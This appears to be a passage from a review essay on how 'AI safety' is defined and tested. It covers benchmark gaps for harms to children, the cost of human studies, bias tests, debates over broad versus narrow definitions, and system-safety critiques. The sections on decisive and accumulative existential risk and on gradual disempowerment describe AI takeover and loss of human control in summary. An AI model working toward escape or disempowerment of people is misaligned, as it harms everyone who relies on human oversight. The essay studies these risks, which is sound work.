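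Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of models cannot by themselves anticipate the harms most often reported for children. They ran no benchmarks and infer this from their failure codes, on which the two coders agreed only moderately (0.67, where researchers usually want 0.80 for firm conclusions). Recording only one failure per case may also understate the model's role. The Spanish case counts as misuse, for example, but the app did produce the images, and a tester could have quickly discovered this by giving it a clothed photograph. AILuminate also includes child sexual exploitation among its twelve hazards, although it covers only text. A wider definition of safety would therefore add little for the largest group of harms, because preventing them requires someone to test the app and keep it off the market if it fails.

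The better examples of harms that benchmarks miss are the 146 incidents in which the main failure was over-reliance or a misleadingly human-like design, and the 79 cases of compulsive use. In these cases, each reply can pass a test while the conversation as a whole does harm. The true numbers are probably higher, because news reports and lawsuits tend to concern sudden events, and a child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never appear in a database. If neither tests nor incident records have a category for this kind of harm, each will seem to confirm the other, as Bowker and Star found with medical classifications.

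### Cost, law and access to users

Tests that involve people take far longer and cost far more than tests of text. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to studying people (2.6), followed by funding (2.3) and finding participants (1.8). One interviewee had to give up a $300,000 study after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. The $300,000 study involved neuroscience, so the usual difference in cost is probably smaller.

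Researchers in every discipline said they would value more research with people than they were doing. This counts against the idea that a narrow definition was holding them back, since they already thought such evidence belonged in their field. Their answers may overstate interest among researchers generally, because most were recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI and all volunteered. Habit and status also mattered. Technical researchers saw less advantage in human studies than sociotechnical researchers did. One theorist avoided such studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

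Cost explains well why tests, including those for bias, use single messages, and it would have had the same effect before 2023. It is a weaker explanation for the largest developers, which can afford trials with volunteers. They have run such trials for biological weapons and, in Google DeepMind's case, for manipulation, and their frameworks set thresholds for both. When a company can afford only some human studies, its definition of a serious danger probably influences which ones it chooses. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it helped to run the month-long trial of ChatGPT before it had a safety category for emotional reliance.

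Law may explain part of AILuminate's list. At least seven of its twelve hazards are crimes or common grounds for a lawsuit, including defamation and breach of copyright. Yu and colleagues show how a company could estimate the legal cost of copyright failures. They start from a model that failed 0.6% of copyright tests and assume 3.6 million queries a year, of which 1% try to get round the safeguards. If 0.2% of the resulting failures lead to legal action, at about $31,600 each, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year. A harm that gives no grounds for legal action, such as a lost friendship, can't be priced this way. But AILuminate also left out discrimination, which is illegal in many countries. One defamatory reply can be enough for a lawsuit, whereas discrimination usually shows only across many replies, so the list seems to favour legal risks that were also easy to test.

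For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models and surveyed another 86. Most knew about risks such as biased output and leaked data, but they often did too little about them, especially when choosing a model. They complained most about a lack of guidance from policy and regulation, and they also wanted standard benchmarks. An official definition with a test attached might therefore make a big difference to how they handle these risks. The study covers only direct technical harms, so it doesn't show whether a definition and test would have the same effect for dependence.

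Limited access to user data is another obstacle. Ghosh and colleagues write that privacy requirements make it almost impossible to use prompts from real conversations, so contractors invent them. Jiao and colleagues had to work from voluntary databases because no law specifically requires companies to report incidents involving children. OpenAI had real conversations for years before it built its test for emotional reliance, so access alone was not enough.

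### When the tool comes first

Sometimes a measuring tool exists before the safety category and comes to define it. In language models, "toxicity" came to mean whatever the comment-moderation program Perspective scored highly, and "harmless" came to mean whatever raters did not object to in a single reply. The robot engineers knew that pain was only a stand-in for injury, but the difference between measure and harm was easier to forget with toxicity because both had the same name.

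This happened more gradually with AILuminate's planned test for bias. The working group began with the many kinds of social bias that researchers have documented, then narrowed its scope to make the work "more tractable". Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot limited to stereotypes about men and women in American English. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as one about a girl who does ballet and one about a boy who does. A program scores how positive each reply sounds, and the difference between the two scores is the measure of bias. The group chose stereotypes that researchers had already documented and left room to add other kinds of bias. If MLCommons adopted the pilot unchanged, a chatbot could get a good grade for bias because its replies about the girl and the boy sounded equally positive, but still rank a woman's job application below a man's.

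## The argument over how wide safety should be, 2023 to 2026

A model that ranks women's job applications below men's raises three questions that people often argue about as if they were one. Is the bias a safety problem? How much money and attention does it deserve, compared with the risk that a model could help someone make a pathogen? Should the developer's safety team, the employer, a court or an equality regulator deal with it? Someone could consistently answer that the bias isn't a safety problem, that it deserves more money than the pathogen risk, and that a regulator should handle it.

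Researchers and campaigners have nevertheless fought hardest over the first question, because they expect the meaning of "safety" to influence the answers to the other two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

### What the word should cover

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the widest definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. They compare this with two narrower definitions that they think often guide the field in practice. One limits AI safety to catastrophes from future systems, and the other to the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

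They ask what a definition of AI safety should do for the people who use it, and first test whether it explains why the field's central research belongs together. The catastrophic definition does badly. Researchers who study how models work inside, or how attackers fool them, mostly experiment on existing models, and their methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb for the same reason, because it learned both from its training text. The engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

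Critics may object that a definition this wide excludes nothing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it leaves out research on who has legitimate power over AI, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation. These exclusions do limit the definition, but how much it covers still depends on what counts as harm, which it doesn't specify. For example, if an office worker asks ChatGPT about her spreadsheet instead of asking a colleague, the two lose a conversation. The definition would cover that loss only for people who already consider it a harm.

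Both sides also appeal to history. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used "AI safety" to refer to largely theoretical catastrophes. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that foundational work on the subject had always defined safety broadly. Neither account fits the 2016 agenda very well, because it used "AI safety" for accidents such as a robot breaking a vase and treated fairness and privacy as related topics.

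Fearnley and Habli start from the older safety-science definition of safety, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They argue that "safety" has since undergone concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one and has since broadened.

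| Direction | Bullying now includes | The safety of AI now includes |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, to new kinds of harm | Abuse between adults at work, shunning, and abuse online | Biased hiring and lending, propaganda that weakens democracy, and a superintelligent system that escapes human control |
| Vertical, to milder harm | Acts that are unintentional, happen once or target an equal | Anxiety after a manipulative chatbot conversation, and low mood from a social media feed that encourages comparison |

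The first row is awkward for people who want to reserve "safety" for preventing extinction, because extinction is as new to safety science as discrimination is.

Fearnley and Habli support their argument with examples from official documents and research papers, which show that people use the wider meanings but not how often. One example also shows that a definition can narrow again. Britain's AI Safety Institute once listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety, but in 2025 the government ended the institute's work on bias.

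They decline to say whether the widening is progress. One benefit is that a team examining several harms together may notice how they interact. Another is that, because "safe" could mean many things, a developer has to state in its safety case which harms it considered and for whom it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The drawbacks include quarrels between factions and an impossibly long list of duties. After the Bletchley summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". A loose definition can also let a company present general improvements in its model's abilities as advances in safety.

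Fearnley and colleagues propose that safety should include psychological harm but not systemic harm. They cite social media as a precedent, because evidence about its effects on users led to new rules against psychological risks. They exclude systemic harm because of the limits of current safety methods. Those limits are a reason to give the work to people with other methods, but they don't show that discrimination is outside the meaning of safety.

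### Which harms deserve the money

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second test is whether a definition helps reduce harm. They imagine three research communities. The first funds whatever it expects to prevent the most harm from AI. The second considers only projects about future catastrophes, and the third only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first to do best because the others automatically reject some useful projects. In the second community, two teams might run nearly the same experiment on a present-day model, and only the team that promised lessons for future systems would count as doing safety research.

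The argument is less decisive than it looks, because it almost defines the first community as successful. A real community with a wide remit could still choose its problems badly. For example, it might favor harms that are easy to measure, and a separate fund for unprecedented dangers could correct that mistake.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply to the related worry that catastrophes would lose priority by saying that work on them would still come first if it had the most merit. They suspect it wouldn't, but give no estimate, and one would be very hard to make. Suppose a project would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average. If the true reduction is one in a hundred million, the average falls to 80. A project certain to save 500 lives by correcting a biased medical system would be worse than the extinction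 project in the first case and better in the second. A definition of safety that includes both projects doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, told Albergotti that broadening definitions is usually foolish. He wants one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' loans fair, because the two problems need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risks, likewise advised people worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes". This is good advice about clarity, and the fear behind it is that a broader definition of safety will draw attention and money away from preventing extinction. Yudkowsky guessed that some bias researchers were broadening the definition for that purpose, but he gave no evidence of their motives.

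The fear that using the word "safety" more broadly would take resources from technical safety research could be justified regardless of motive, because more projects would compete for a fixed budget. But the budget has not been fixed. In Silva and Oduro's count, which used a narrow definition of safety, safety papers at leading conferences rose steeply between 2020 and 2025, while ethics papers kept roughly the same share. It is impossible to tell from the count how many safety papers there would have been without the broader usage, or how many dealt with extinction. The increase still makes it hard to argue that the broader usage was depriving technical safety research of resources.

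Albergotti reports a second fear, that disputes over diversity would make all AI safety look partisan and so endanger uncontroversial work, such as preventing bioweapons. Events in 2025 partly support this, since the American government dropped "AI safety" and fairness together from its agreement with research partners. But a narrower definition of safety might not have satisfied the commerce secretary, who had complained about regulation as well as censorship.

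Advocates of work on preventing catastrophe have also stretched the word "safety". Wang notes that people who fear China will win a race to build powerful AI treat limits on exports of advanced chips as a safety measure. Calling them "safety" hides a trade-off, because the limits could also increase tension between the United States and China and so make a catastrophe more likely.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

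A few philosophers and AI researchers have argued that the field need not choose between social harm and catastrophe, because the first can lead to the second. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

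The disruptions are mostly familiar social harms, including manipulation, surveillance, economic upheaval and loss of trust. These harms can make each other worse. For example, people who no longer trust news or elections may not accept a government's response to a cyberattack. Suppose a society can absorb shocks of up to size 100 but loses 3 points of that capacity each year. After 20 years its limit is 40, and a shock of 50, which it would have survived at the start, causes it to collapse. Investigators who looked only at the final shock would miss most of the cause.

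Kasirzadeh doesn't try to estimate the critical thresholds. This is a serious gap, because without an estimate nobody can tell a society approaching collapse from one coping with many problems. The hypothesis also gives a researcher who cares only about extinction a reason to study some social harms, but not all of them. A hiring program could wrong thousands of women by treating them unfairly without making civilisation any more fragile, and the argument would then give that researcher no reason to study it.

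Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no final shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people's work and thought.
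3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules and so grow richer.
6. People eventually cannot command resources or influence decisions, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

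The argument depends mostly on its second step. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. The comparison suggests only a tendency, since Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a democracy.

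This failure could occur while the economy is booming and every AI system does exactly what its owner asks at every step, so a test of whether a model follows instructions would not reveal it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would protect incomes but make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They also argue that people who noticed the process would struggle to stop it, because a firm or country that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They suggest starting by measuring the process, for instance by recording what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how common and deep people's relationships with AI have become. Emotional attachment to a chatbot would then count as a sign of a change in society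 as well as a possible harm to the user.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat technology as what drives history. In them, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that people also respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. Similarly, fear of AI could produce political movements, bans or violent conflict long before the technology reaches the stage people fear.

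This is a strong objection to the early part of the story. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with automated police and surveillance could stop protests before they began. But until a state has automated its police, it needs officers who might side with the protesters. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed. His argument makes the outcome less predictable, and some of the conflicts he has in mind could themselves be disasters.

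Existing rules would cover neither route. California's SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident, and the frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for what one model can do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a version in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford necessities. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Finance and labour ministries, which do not test models, would have to do much of that work.

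### Safety outside the model

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, found no concise definition of safety that everyone used. The participants did agree that safety depends on context. Water spilled by a robot is a nuisance in a laboratory but could injure a frail person at home.

Researchers in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies machines together with the people and organisations around them, include context in their definition of safety. Roel Dobbe, who had re-examined the 2016 agenda with Deborah Raji, applied this view to the International AI Safety Report, a 2025 survey by 96 experts that defined safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that this definition confuses safety with reliability. A face-recognition system that never makes a mistake is reliable, but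 a government could use it to persecute a minority. A weather model that is sometimes wrong can still be safe to use in aviation, because live measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar case from past disasters in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a score for how well a program tells two groups apart, such as harmful and harmless replies. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about American cars. The car industry then wanted safety to mean better roads, better-trained drivers and stricter policing, none of which was the manufacturers' job. Nader widened the meaning of safety to include the car's design and the "second collision", in which passengers hit the interior.

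Their clearest AI example is a program that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It treated the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved the problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

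Kroll and colleagues also describe how organisations shift blame to the person nearest the accident. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact, and they apply it to Uber's safety driver in Tempe. A nurse assigned to check a medical chatbot's advice could be blamed in the same way.

Kroll and colleagues suggest that AI developers could learn from how large technology companies keep their websites running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows a service to be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its allowance, engineers can delay new features, and an executive who overrules them has to go through a formal review. Kroll and colleagues think the rule works mainly because its supporters persuaded company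 leaders to commit in advance to putting a reputation for reliability ahead of quick releases. Where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, they expect that pressure will have to come from outside, for instance from regulation.

The system-safety view is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Safety claims require a known use, and these models have thousands, so Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler systems for many critical jobs. Simpler systems may be right for a hospital, but companies already release general models, and a developer that publishes one for anybody to download loses control of how people use it. Testing the model before release is therefore one of the few precautions available, even if it can't prove the model is safe.

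Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions, because they think such questions distract from harm in actual systems. This is in tension with the first lesson they draw from past disasters, that organisations often fail to imagine what could go wrong. System safety also requires analysts to start by naming the losses to avoid. Once somebody has decided that unequal care is a loss, analysts can trace how a health program came to neglect Black patients. Koopman and Widen made that kind of decision explicit for driverless cars when they redefined loss.

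### Who should handle a harm

In his best argument, Albergotti asks readers to imagine that OSHA, the American workplace regulator, had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check every product and cut carbon emissions as well as prevent injuries. No agency could do all of that competently. But the comparison doesn't show that the other problems matter less, and several agencies can regulate the same factory.

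Dividing the work is harder inside a company that builds models, because a change meant to prevent one harm can cause another. When DeepMind's researchers made a language model less toxic, it became worse at predicting text about women. A team responsible only for toxicity could have reported a success. This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Fearnley and Habli see some value in keeping the fields distinct, because a boundary can help establish who must prevent a harm and who must answer for it afterwards. The two ideas are compatible, since a company could merge its teams while the law kept discrimination and weapons under different regulators.

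Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson were more concerned with who sets the priorities. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. They argued that technical work alone could not limit either present or future dangers. Lazar helped to organise a workshop at Stanford that November. According to the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Rishi Bommasani suggested there that nobody could identify the best places for the public to intervene until companies were more open about how they develop models.

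Some critics of the industry distrust the wide definition too. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) responds to Kamala Harris's call to address the "full spectrum" of AI risk. He fears that if surveillance and the weakening of workers' power become safety problems, officials will answer them with audits and reporting rules and leave the business model unchanged. He cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that the Truman administration's promise to Black Americans of safety from "lawless violence" produced a more modern police bureaucracy that still used violence lawfully. One historical parallel cannot show that AI policy will go the same way, but MLCommons has already reduced social bias, in its pilot test, to a difference in how positive two replies sound.

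People from several of these camps have written a research agenda together. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) report significant overlap in the outcomes that the groups want. Their co-authors include Kirk-Giannini and David Krueger, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.
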